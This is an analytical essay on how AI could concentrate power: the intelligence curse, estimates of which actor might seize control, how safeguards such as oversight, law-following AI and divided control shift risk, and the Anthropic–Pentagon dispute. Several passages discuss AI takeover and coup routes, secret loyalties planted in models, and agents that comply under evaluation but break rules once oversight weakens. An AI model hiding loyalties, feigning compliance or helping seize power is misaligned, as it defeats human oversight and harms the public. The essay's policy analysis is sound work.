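The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and poorer citizens than expected. Political scientists disagree about how general this tendency is. Some studies find no effect on democracy, and a few find a benefit. Norway is the best-known exception. Drago and Laine attribute its success to the stable democracy and competent civil service it had before it found oil. They doubt many countries could copy it.

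Another explanation, from Hadshar, is that oil provides only about 30% of Norway's government revenue, compared with roughly 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If the share is what matters, even Norway's institutions might not survive an economy in which nearly all revenue comes from AI. But the share can't be the whole explanation. By Drago and Laine's figures, mining provides about a third of state revenue in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is among the world's five poorest countries.

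Oman is a harder case for the theory because it was not a democracy. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell from 263 but was still 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers share the money when they fear a mass revolt.

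Drago and Laine reply that a frightened ruler still has no economic reason to invest in people and can return to repression once the danger has passed. They also expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolt much less frightening. This is a reasonable answer about the future, but in giving it they concede that an autocrat's fear of losing power can outweigh the economic incentive. The curse therefore depends on AI weakening both of a ruler's reasons for caring about people, their economic value and the threat that they will revolt.

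Pensioners and unemployed people in democracies seem to be a counterexample, since they keep their votes and benefits without producing much. Hadshar agrees that ideals as well as incentives protect people, but points out that only a minority of the world lives in democracies and that AI could change people's ideals quickly. The comparison with pensioners is also imperfect, because the working taxpayers who support them expect to retire one day, whereas the owners of an automated economy would not expect to become poor.

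Critics on the LessWrong copy of *The Intelligence Curse* also questioned its timing. One argued that economic pressures act slowly, so people are more likely to lose control through coups, propaganda and lobbying. The reply was that AI could compress decades of change into a few years, and that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role. On this account, the curse is a cause of the other threats as well as an alternative to them, but the reply doesn't show that the curse would act first. According to the same reply, even if governments could escape competitive pressure by coordinating, perfect coordination between the American and Chinese governments might just produce a "dual oligarchy" ruling over everyone else.

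### Does a class of thousands count?

The intelligence curse could leave power with everyone who owns a large stake in AI, perhaps thousands of people. Hadshar reports that some researchers worry mainly about one person or a handful being in charge, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people having unchecked power. Stead and Hobbs require a single actor or a small group, but don't specify how small.

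A good reason to exclude such a class is that its members can restrain one another. Ten thousand owners would disagree about many things, and any owner who tried to become a tyrant would face 9,999 others with something to lose. The owners might also have no common will, in which case calling the class an actor would be misleading.

Venice shows how little this can help everyone else. From 1297 the city largely restricted its Great Council to a hereditary nobility, which came to number around 2,000 men. The nobles were very good at preventing one-man rule, and in 1355 they had the doge, Marino Faliero, beheaded for plotting to make himself prince. But ordinary Venetians stayed shut out of government until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797. If a class controlled the whole world, there would be no outside power to remove it.

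Ten thousand people are also only about one in 800,000 of the world's population. It may matter little to everyone else whether these rulers vote among themselves. It matters more whether they disagree enough to need outside support, because a faction that needs allies has a reason to offer outsiders something. A threat model that includes such a class should therefore specify whether its members still need anyone outside it.

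### AI systems as an actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that AI already screens job applicants, decides on loans and filters the news with little human involvement, so laws that treat it as a tool don't account for some of the power it exercises. They don't claim that these systems are conscious or deserve legal personhood.

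A model can reject a loan application without having any goals of its own. The bank chose the model, set the rules and can switch it off, so by the blocking test the bank is the actor. Blaming the model could also help the bank avoid responsibility. The case for counting AI as an actor gets stronger as it gets harder to switch off. Drago and Laine imagine AI replacing a company's staff from the bottom up, until the board replaces the chief executive too. They call this last stage their most speculative. The directors would still have the legal right to remove the AI, but they might not dare to if nobody knew how to run the company without it.

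Even then, AI might be no more a single actor than humanity is. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require AI systems to cooperate or seek power. Thousands of systems with different owners and goals could together run the economy, with none controlling much of it. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be low even though people had lost power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, and lists the responsible entity as "variable". Such an outcome would not meet Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, because no single actor or small group would have gained the power, although most people would be disempowered and unable to reverse it.

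Another reason to consider AI systems separately from their owners is that the systems could come to need people less. In the mathematical model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI lineages that serve people have an advantage while they depend on people to restore them after failures, but this advantage shrinks as AI learns to restore itself. Punishing bad behaviour helps up to a point, but harsh penalties combined with poor inspection can favour systems that only appear to comply. Even AI that remains aligned may not do enough to sustain the human population.

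Hadshar partly agrees with the researchers who see little point in separating human rulers from AI ones. She separates them to make the subject easier to analyse, and is also sympathetic to the view that power can shift harmfully without becoming concentrated. She thinks the difference is mostly one of emphasis, since researchers on gradual disempowerment study impersonal forces while people who study coups look for someone with a plan. She would consider both. But although an audit for secret loyalties might expose an army's AI that covertly served one man, it would not detect a problem in a thousand systems that each did what their owners wanted.

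## Which actor experts think most likely to gain control

Few people have published numerical estimates of which actor is most likely to gain control. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, posted in November 2026, the pseudonymous LessWrong author nonplus (2026) put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Forethought's newsletter carries the same post.

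The 23% estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend. Someone who sees an 80% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that developers will have solved alignment if it arrives, would multiply 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 to get about 9%. This excludes any chance of the same outcome if alignment is only partly solved.

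Assuming that alignment is solved also makes a takeover by people easier. Forethought points out that AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup follow nearly the same basic story, in which someone develops superhuman AI and it seizes power either for itself or for the small group that controls it. If the AI reliably obeys, it won't seize power for itself, and a plotter needn't fear that it will turn on him.

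### Heads of government and company heads

Routes involving heads of government account for more than half of nonplus's 23% estimate. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. Routes involving only a company leader have a lower total, about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and stop it.

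If no route counts towards both figures, heads of government account for between 11.5 and 15 percentage points, leaving at most 3.5 for others, such as generals. The company routes still make up about a third of the total. The other 77% includes any future in which a few hundred officials or a few thousand owners rule everyone else, as well as those in which power stays widely spread.

The low figure for companies is compatible with Forethought's view that company leaders pose the greatest risk of secret loyalties, because hiding a loyalty in a model is only part of taking over a country.

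The percentages combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a forecast into steps can expose a mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks a company has a 20% chance of getting far enough ahead to take over, a 30% chance of trying if it does, and a 25% chance of getting past the government if it tries. Multiplying these gives 1.5%, so a forecaster whose first guess was 10% would have to explain the difference. But the multiplication adds no evidence, and if each input could be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 12%.

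### Amodei's order of worry

Amodei gave a ranking without probabilities in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He said he worried most about actors with the best access to AI, the most political power to begin with, or a history of repression, and he listed four in order of severity:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, which already runs a high-tech surveillance state in the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI.
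2. Democracies that are competitive in AI, whose governments could turn tools meant for foreign enemies on their own people.
3. Other autocracies with large data centres, which can't develop the best models but could seize the machines that run them.
4. AI companies, which have the models and the expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

He admitted that the last entry was awkward for him to write as the head of an AI company. A sceptic could add that putting it last served his interests.

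The list mixes a party, two groups of countries and a type of firm, which makes some dangers hard to place. A president who used an AI company's models to stay in office illegally would fall partly under the second entry and partly under the fourth, even though nonplus considers that kind of alliance one of the two most likely routes. The list also has no entry for a single person. If one man took control of the Chinese party's AI and no longer needed his colleagues, the first entry would still name the party.

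Another difference is that Amodei orders the actors by severity, which can reflect how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, while nonplus estimates only the likelihood. Suppose rule by one actor has a 5% chance and a harm of 100, and rule by another has a 10% chance and a harm of 40. The expected harms are 5 and 4, so the less likely actor is the greater worry. Amodei could therefore accept all of nonplus's probabilities and keep his own order.

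They do agree that governments are a bigger danger than companies acting alone, and for similar reasons. A head of government already has a claim to obedience, which a company would have to acquire. Countries also have much larger incomes. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. The largest country would have to double its share to reach half of the total, while any company would have to multiply its share more than fiftyfold. Income is a crude measure of power, since a company could sell very little and still have the only AI capable of defeating an army. But somebody who takes over a large country still starts with far more of the world economy than somebody who takes over a company.

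### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 AI experts assessed 24 risks in late 2025. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest, and exchanging reasons can clear up disagreements that arose only because experts read a question differently.

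Experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields, looking ahead to 2030, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Power centralisation averaged 3.47 in the scenario where organisations and governments carried on as they were. It ranked fourth, but the order of the top four means little because it was only 0.02 behind dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks, which tied at 3.49.

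The experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. With "pragmatic" mitigations, their estimate fell to 11%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague, so the experts may have imagined anything from a few voluntary audits to a strict licensing law.

All the experts, whatever their field, also picked the three risks that concerned them most. Of these experts, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists.

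These figures do not show whose power worried the experts. The survey defined the risk as AI concentrating power and resources "within certain entities or groups", especially those that own or have access to powerful AI. China, Google and an American president with an army of robots loyal to him would all fit that definition. It also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who expected a few companies to get very rich could give the same rating as one who expected a dictatorship.

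Saeri and colleagues did distinguish between developers and governments when they asked who was responsible for addressing each risk. Experts gave the highest ratings across most risks to general-purpose AI developers and "governance actors", a group of governments, regulators and standards bodies. These ratings don't show which actor experts think is most likely to cause harm, because the researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so, and how far it causes the harm. An expert might rate governments highly because they should stop companies from gaining too much power, or because they are the most likely to abuse AI themselves.

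The written comments only hint at which actor the experts thought most likely to gain control. One expert, probably thinking of companies, called power centralisation stubborn because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". Another said that governance actors had to protect the public, which treats the government as the remedy. Neither comment shows what most of the panel believed. A follow-up survey could find out by asking separately about a party, a president, a company head and an alliance.

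### How a threshold can settle the answer

The survey's 18% and nonplus's 23% are figures for different events, so their closeness doesn't mean that the experts roughly agree. The survey's definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a political disaster such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A monopoly could cause $100 billion in losses, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and still be far from controlling humanity's future.

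Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally bad, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They also compare their results with forecasting tournaments, in which people gave AI catastrophes a chance of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. One tournament required more than 800 million deaths for an event to count as a catastrophe. The tournaments asked different people different questions, so the threshold can't fully explain the lower estimates, but it probably made some difference.

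A limit on the number of rulers matters even more here, because it can determine which kind of actor ranks as most likely to gain control. In a hypothetical forecast with five mutually exclusive outcomes, the second starts in an autocracy and the other four start in the same democracy.

| Who ends up in control | Number of people | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A president and a few aides, after a coup | 10 | 8% |
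| The leaders of a ruling party | 20 | 6% |
| A company's founder and top executives | 5 | 4% |
| The main owners of AI companies | 5,000 | 10% |
| The democracy's voters, whose country dominates all others | 200 million | 12% |

The total risk and the most likely ruler both depend on how large a group can count, even when the forecaster's views stay the same. If only groups of fewer than 25 people count, the total risk is 18% and the president is the most likely ruler. If the limit is 10,000 people, the total is 28% and the owners are most likely. With no limit, the total is 40% and a democratic nation is most likely.

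Ranking countries changes the answer again, with the democracy accounting for 34 percentage points and the autocracy for 6. But 22 of those 34 points come from outcomes in which the democracy's own citizens have lost power to a president, a company or a class of owners. That loss would matter to the citizens, though perhaps not to a foreign ministry.

The limit of 25 also applies differently to the two sides of an international race. If China came to dominate the world, nonplus would probably count it, because a few party leaders would be in charge. If the United States did so and remained a democracy, its dominance would not count. That distinction makes sense for someone who fears tyranny above all, but less for a Brazilian or an Indian, who would have no vote in either country. Stead and Hobbs set no number. They write of power in the hands of "very few" but also allow for a single actor,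 so a nation could qualify if it counts as one actor. Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile* refers to "a small group of humans", which seems to exclude a nation of 340 million.

Any exact limit will produce odd results for groups close to it. The Chinese Politburo chosen in 2017 had 25 members, and the one chosen in 2022 had 24. Counting all members would put only the second under nonplus's limit, though nobody would say Chinese politics became more concentrated because the Politburo had one fewer member. Counting only the people who could block the leader would be more sensible but much harder, because outsiders often don't know who they are.

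Many routes also involve more than one unit. Forethought suggests that the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might be to stage a coup in the leading AI country and expand from there. One analyst would classify this under individuals, because one person ends up in charge, and another under nations, because the last step is one country dominating the others. Adding their totals together would count the same scenario twice.

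### How much weight the estimates can bear

Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, but nobody has ever gained control of the whole world. There are historical records of some of the steps, such as coups. Singh found that about half of coup attempts fail, but few of the attempts he studied took place in rich democracies, and none of the plotters had AI to replace soldiers.

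Averaging the estimates of more experts cancels some of the error when some are too pessimistic and others too optimistic, but it doesn't correct a mistake they share, such as expecting governments to notice a dangerous company in time. The survey's confidence interval doesn't account for shared mistakes either, because it describes only how much the average might vary with a different set of similar experts. Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages summarise belief and aren't calibrated to how often such events happen.

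The reasons behind an estimate are more useful than the number because other people can check them. Suppose nonplus's 8% for companies acting alone assumes that governments stop three out of four companies that would otherwise succeed. If governments stopped only half, the estimate would rise to 16%. With the other routes unchanged at 15%, company leaders' share of the total risk would rise from about a third to just over half. Whether presidents or company heads rank first could therefore depend on how much warning governments get. Researchers can study this by looking at what companies have to disclose and how quickly officials respond.

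The best way to spend money on reducing risk depends on how well the available safeguards work against each actor, as well as on how likely each actor is to gain control. A programme that cut the probability of the company routes by a quarter would remove 2 percentage points of risk. One that cut the probability of the head-of-government routes by a tenth would remove at most 1.5, even though those routes are more likely.

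## How each safeguard fares when the actor changes

Many safeguards aimed at companies also change how dangerous heads of government are, though that comparison assumes they don't. Putting officials in charge of a company's models makes it harder for the company's founder to misuse them and easier for the officials to do so. This is risk displacement, where a safeguard lowers one actor's chance of taking control while raising another's.

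nonplus assigns 8% to routes in which a company acts alone, and the other 15% can be treated as government routes. An oversight law might halve the company risk, because inspectors would probably catch a founder hiding a powerful model, but raise the government risk by a third, because a president could use the inspectors to gain control of the models. The company risk would then fall from 8% to 4% and the government risk would rise from 15% to 20%. The total would rise from 23% to 24%, even though the law reduced company risk as its supporters promised.

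The general rule is to multiply each route's probability *p* by the factor *f* by which the measure changes it, then add the results:

New total = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

A measure makes a route less likely if its factor is below 1 and more likely if it is above 1. In the example, the law lowers the company risk by 4 percentage points, so a relative rise of 4/15 (about 27%) in the government risk would cancel the benefit.

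Adding the routes assumes that they don't overlap, but an alliance between a president and a company head could easily appear on both lists. If 3 percentage points on each list came from the same alliances, the total before the law would be 20%, made up of 5% for companies alone, 12% for governments alone and 3% for alliances. Alliances would also need their own factor, since oversight may do nothing when the overseer and the company are working together. With a factor of 1 for alliances, the total after the law would be 2.5 + 16 + 3, or 21.5%.

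### Eight safeguards and four actors

The table is written from the viewpoint of the United States. The "rival nation" is a country such as China that might dominate the others, and the government is the US government. The individual could be a president or a company head, and the two often need separate answers.

| Safeguard | Rival nation | Firm | Ruling party or government | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
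| National lead | Helps: the rival can't get far ahead | Harms: officials hesitate to restrain the firms that provide the lead | Harms: AI that beats foreign armies also works at home | Harms: no foreign power could resist whoever controls the lead |
| One national project | Helps a little: it pools chips, but the rival may speed up | Helps: no independent frontier firm remains | Harms: the government controls the only frontier models | Harms: a plotter has to capture only one organisation |
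| Government oversight of developers | No effect: the rival trains its models elsewhere | Helps: inspectors can find hidden models | Harms: officials gain influence over the models | Helps against a company head, harms if a president controls the inspectors |
| Several rival developers | Harms a little: they divide the chips and give spies more targets | Helps: customers can switch | Helps a little: the government needs only one willing supplier | Helps against a company head, but much less against a president |
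| Wide access to models | Harms: the rival gets them too | Helps: the firm loses its exclusive advantage | Helps: opponents and journalists can check official claims | Helps against a company head, but much less against a president |
| Law-following AI | No effect: the rival trains AI on its own laws | Helps: the AI refuses illegal schemes | Helps until the government changes the law | Helps: the AI refuses to join an illegal coup |
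| Audits for hidden loyalties | Helps: they may expose foreign tampering | Helps: they may expose loyalty to the developer | No effect on loyalty that the government openly demands | Helps against a company head, no effect on a president's openly loyal AI |
| Transparency with whistleblower protection | Harms a little: the rival reads the disclosures | Helps: staff can report misconduct | Helps, unless the government classifies the work | Helps while people still do enough of the work to notice |

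A Brazilian would fill in some of these cells differently. An American lead protects Brazil from Chinese dominance but exposes it to American dominance.

### One project or several

Merging all Western efforts to build AGI into a single project is a good safeguard against firms concentrating power but a poor one against governments doing so. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out the arguments on both sides.

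A single project would stop Western companies from racing one another, giving them less reason to neglect safety. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it first appears, because teams inside the project could still race and a government could instead regulate several companies. Companies also sometimes compete on safety. They examine rivals' systems for faults and publish safety research to look responsible, and a monopoly would have less reason to do either.

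Pooling American chips might also extend the lead over China. A longer lead could let the United States slow down at the dangerous stage between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own developers, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the American project. And a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause while ahead.

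The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems for thieves to attack and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a much more attractive target. Forethought thinks a merger would be more likely to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal them.

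The merger would more clearly concentrate power inside the country. The merged project would have more resources than any one company does now, and no domestic competitor would have the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would also be under less pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The president, who can't personally supervise ten companies, could closely follow one project.

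A charter could limit these dangers, for instance by barring the project from lobbying or investing in media companies and requiring it to let many companies adapt and sell its models. But a monopoly would sell good products only as long as the policy lasted, while companies with competitors have to do so to survive. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules. Its best guess was that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though it was very uncertain.

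That judgement depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Each additional project is another chance for someone to build a system nobody can control. If five projects each had an independent 4% chance of building one, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, compared with 4% for a single project. Someone who believed those numbers could reasonably accept a higher risk of a coup in order to have only one project. The risks wouldn't be independent, though, because developers use similar methods and would learn from one another's accidents.

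Rising costs would not necessarily force developers to merge, though supporters of a merger sometimes say they make it inevitable and that the government should plan a good one now. If AGI brought in $250 billion and cost $100 billion to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. A government that wants to be closely involved can also hire several companies as contractors, as it does for aircraft.

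Forethought thinks it matters more how well a country's AI projects are designed than whether there is one project or several. A single project could do only safety testing and pre-training (the large first stage of training) and leave private companies to adapt and sell the models. If there were several projects, each could need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. That would slow a race, but whoever controlled the body could decide which companies were allowed to compete.

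### Who oversees the overseers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends stronger government oversight of AI developers, with technical experts working for the legislature as well as the executive. A reader of the report's LessWrong copy suggested that a cynical leader might respond by installing allies to supervise or run the labs, so that any seizure of power would be by the leader's own side. The reader offered this as food for thought and did not endorse it, but it shows how oversight could shift the risk from one actor to another.

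Regulators' independence can weaken, as it already has in the United States. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Even a fully justified investigation may give the president leverage over the companies if he can replace the investigators.

Oversight shifts some risk to the overseers, and how much depends on what they can do. An inspector who can only read test results gives the government information. An official who can also block a model's release could demand a favour for allowing it. Officials who can change how a company trains its models pose the greatest danger, because they could add the loyalty they were supposed to look for.

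A legislature could therefore give inspectors broad access, allow them to block releases only on specified safety grounds, and forbid them to alter training. It could also send their findings to opposition members and courts. California's SB 53 already helps, because the companies' risk summaries go to a state government that the president doesn't run.

If this design still halved the company risk but raised the government risk by only a tenth, the total risk would be 4 + 16.5, or 20.5%. That is 2.5 points lower than with no oversight, whereas the cruder law raised it. Enforcement would be slower, though, because inspectors who found something dangerous might have to persuade a judge before anyone could stop it.

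### Wide access and misuse

Giving more people access to advanced models helps guard against both firms and governments, because it reduces the advantage of whoever has the best AI. Cotra would require companies to sell the models they use internally. Forethought suggests weaker rules for a leading developer, such as requiring it to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute.

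The weight-sharing rule would limit the leader's advantage in effective computation to roughly tenfold. At the earlier rate of 30-fold growth a year, a tenfold lead equals about eight months of progress (ln 10 / ln 30 of a year). If automated research packed three years of progress into one, the same lead would take less than three months to build. The rule would therefore force a leader to share sooner when its lead was growing fastest. But an inspector would have to measure effective computation correctly, and companies would have a strong incentive to dispute the figure.

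Wide access also makes misuse easier. In an invented example, 50 million people can use a model that is good at biology. One in a million of them would try to make a pathogen with it, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one of the 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If only 20,000 institutions had access and the same proportion misused it, the chance would be about 0.04%.

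Much of the protection against concentrated power could come from giving the model's most dangerous abilities to a few hundred independent organisations, including courts, opposition parties, newspapers, universities and rival developers, without giving them to all 50 million people. The public could use a version that refused to help with pathogens. Releasing the weights to everyone would make that restriction much less useful, because users could train the refusals away and the developer couldn't take the model back.

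Someone still has to choose the organisations. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which made its Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company briefed senior officials before giving outsiders access to the model and later gave access to government partners. News reports cited in the order said the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos.

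Giving defenders a head start makes sense if the feared actors are criminals or foreign hackers. It is less reassuring if the feared actor is the American government, because an intelligence agency gets the model before most of the people who might need protection from that agency. Restricting access can therefore reduce misuse by the public while leaving fewer others able to match the most powerful users.

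### Law-following AI

Another approach is to restrict what the AI will do instead of who can access it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. It uses "agents" to mean systems that can perform computer-based tasks as well as human experts. An agent asked to falsify accounts or hack a ministry should refuse, even if its owner insists. The proposal would give agents legal duties, including under criminal law, without making them legal persons or giving them a person's rights.

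An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, specifies that laws should apply to an AI as they would to a human. Many crimes depend on what a person knew or intended, and a lawyer could otherwise argue that software neither knows nor intends anything. Under this rule, an AI should refuse an order if obeying it would make a soldier guilty of conspiracy.

AI agents that refuse illegal orders are a good safeguard against an individual. A company head who told his AI researchers to plant a secret loyalty in the army's systems would be asking them to commit a crime. If a president lost an election and ordered drones to surround Congress, the drones would refuse, as human officers might have. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, therefore want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government power.

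Legal limits fail when the feared actor writes the law. Germany in 1933 shows how quickly that can happen. On 28 February, the day after a fire at the parliament building, an emergency decree suspended constitutional protections and let the police detain people without charge, and they arrested thousands of Communists. On 23 March, with the Communist deputies in prison, in hiding or abroad and stormtroopers in the chamber, parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament's consent.

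Law-following police software could have refused to help Hitler's stormtroopers, whose beatings and kidnappings were crimes. It would probably have helped with arrests made under the Reichstag Fire Decree. Once the Enabling Act let the cabinet make laws alone, the software would have served the regime more reliably than police officers, who sometimes choose not to enforce the law. Law-following AI does at least force a would-be dictator to change the law first, which gives opponents some warning. In Germany, they had 52 days between Hitler's appointment as chancellor and the vote on the Enabling Act.

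An actor who can't change the law may still control how officials interpret it. In August 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised the CIA that waterboarding would not violate the law against torture. The department withdrew its main torture memo in 2004. An AI that followed the government's lawyers would have assisted the interrogators in the meantime. One that relied on its own reading of the statute might have refused, but then the company that trained it would have had some of a court's power to interpret the law.

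Developers could require an AI to follow court rulings over officials' opinions, and to wait for a judge before taking part in drastic action that no court has considered. Waiting would work for a mass arrest but not for missile defence, where an hour's delay means losing. The design therefore needs exceptions for emergencies, which are when leaders most often claim new powers.

The AI also has to keep obeying the law when nobody is checking. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) considers the legal half of the proposal workable, since legal systems already recognise some bodies that have duties but not full personhood, but is more doubtful about the engineering. An agent might obey the law during evaluation and break it once oversight weakens, and auditors have so far struggled to expose hidden objectives in models trained to conceal them.

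### Dividing control

The coup report's other measures mostly divide control. Forethought asks developers to add rules against helping with coups to the specifications for their models' behaviour, then test whether the models comply. It also asks them to check for secret loyalties, secure their systems against tampering, disclose their models' capabilities and their own use of computing power, and share powerful capabilities with several independent parties. It wants governments to require all this through contracts and legislation.

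The report recommends that governments set rules against using their AI to serve partisan interests, and that they buy military AI systems from more than one supplier. No single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Governments should avoid merging AI developers unless other risks make it necessary, and should design any merged project to resist a coup.

The measures for developers work mainly against company heads, and those for military AI work mainly against presidents and generals, which is a good reason to adopt both. But a president has an obvious interest in the rules for companies and may have to sign the rules that would restrain him, so a government might adopt only the measures for developers.

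The simplest form of divided control requires several people to approve an order. If three keyholders each have an independent 30% chance of refusing an illegal order, it goes ahead 34% of the time when all three must agree and 78% when two are enough. But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a legitimate order, the unanimous rule stops about 14% of legitimate orders and the two-out-of-three rule stops fewer than 1%. An army may accept the unanimous rule for domestic operations and reject it for air defence, but neither rule helps much if the president appoints all three keyholders.

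Countries could also divide control between themselves. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores whether several governments should build AGI together, and what the best version would look like. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, is a precedent. The American member started with 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member had, so the United States could block them but not make them alone.

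A similar rule for AGI would protect the smaller members from American dominance. It might also restrain a president who wanted to use the project against Americans, because foreign governments could refuse to allow it. But if the data centres were all in Texas, he could send troops to take them. Placing essential machines in several countries would make them harder to seize but easier to spy on. The rule would do little to protect citizens if the governments agreed to help one another stay in power.

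### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Several of these problems came before two courts in 2026, in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

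On 24 February the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred the military's contractors from doing any business with the company.

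Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions, and the argument behind the accusation is serious. Voters chose the president, and Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, but nobody elected Dario Amodei. If a company can add its own restrictions to those laws, a private board decides part of the country's defence policy. Anyone who worries about firms gaining too much power should be uneasy about that, even if the restrictions are good.

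Amodei set out Anthropic's position in a public statement on 26 February, the day before Hegseth made that accusation. He said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing, and Anthropic believed that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the department switch suppliers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

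On 27 August that court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The department could choose another supplier, it said, but could not punish Anthropic so broadly. The court also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, one of his under secretaries had emailed Amodei about a possible contract and written "I think we are very close here".

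The government did better in Washington, where Anthropic had challenged a parallel designation under a different law. In April the appeals court declined to suspend that designation. The judges gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September a divided panel upheld the designation, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

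The two rulings can coexist because the statutes differ. The California case concerned a law about sabotage by an "adversary". The law in the Washington case covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product, and the majority held that good intentions were irrelevant. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department couldn't keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

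Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favouring the executive. The designation remains in force until the court acts.

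Whether Anthropic's restrictions amount to a veto depends on how many other suppliers the Pentagon has. Hegseth said there were many. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so Anthropic's refusal did not stop the government from getting AI. That refusal would have been much closer to a veto if Anthropic had been the only capable developer. Competition between suppliers makes a company's restrictions less threatening to democracy, but it also makes them a weaker check on a government that intends to abuse AI.

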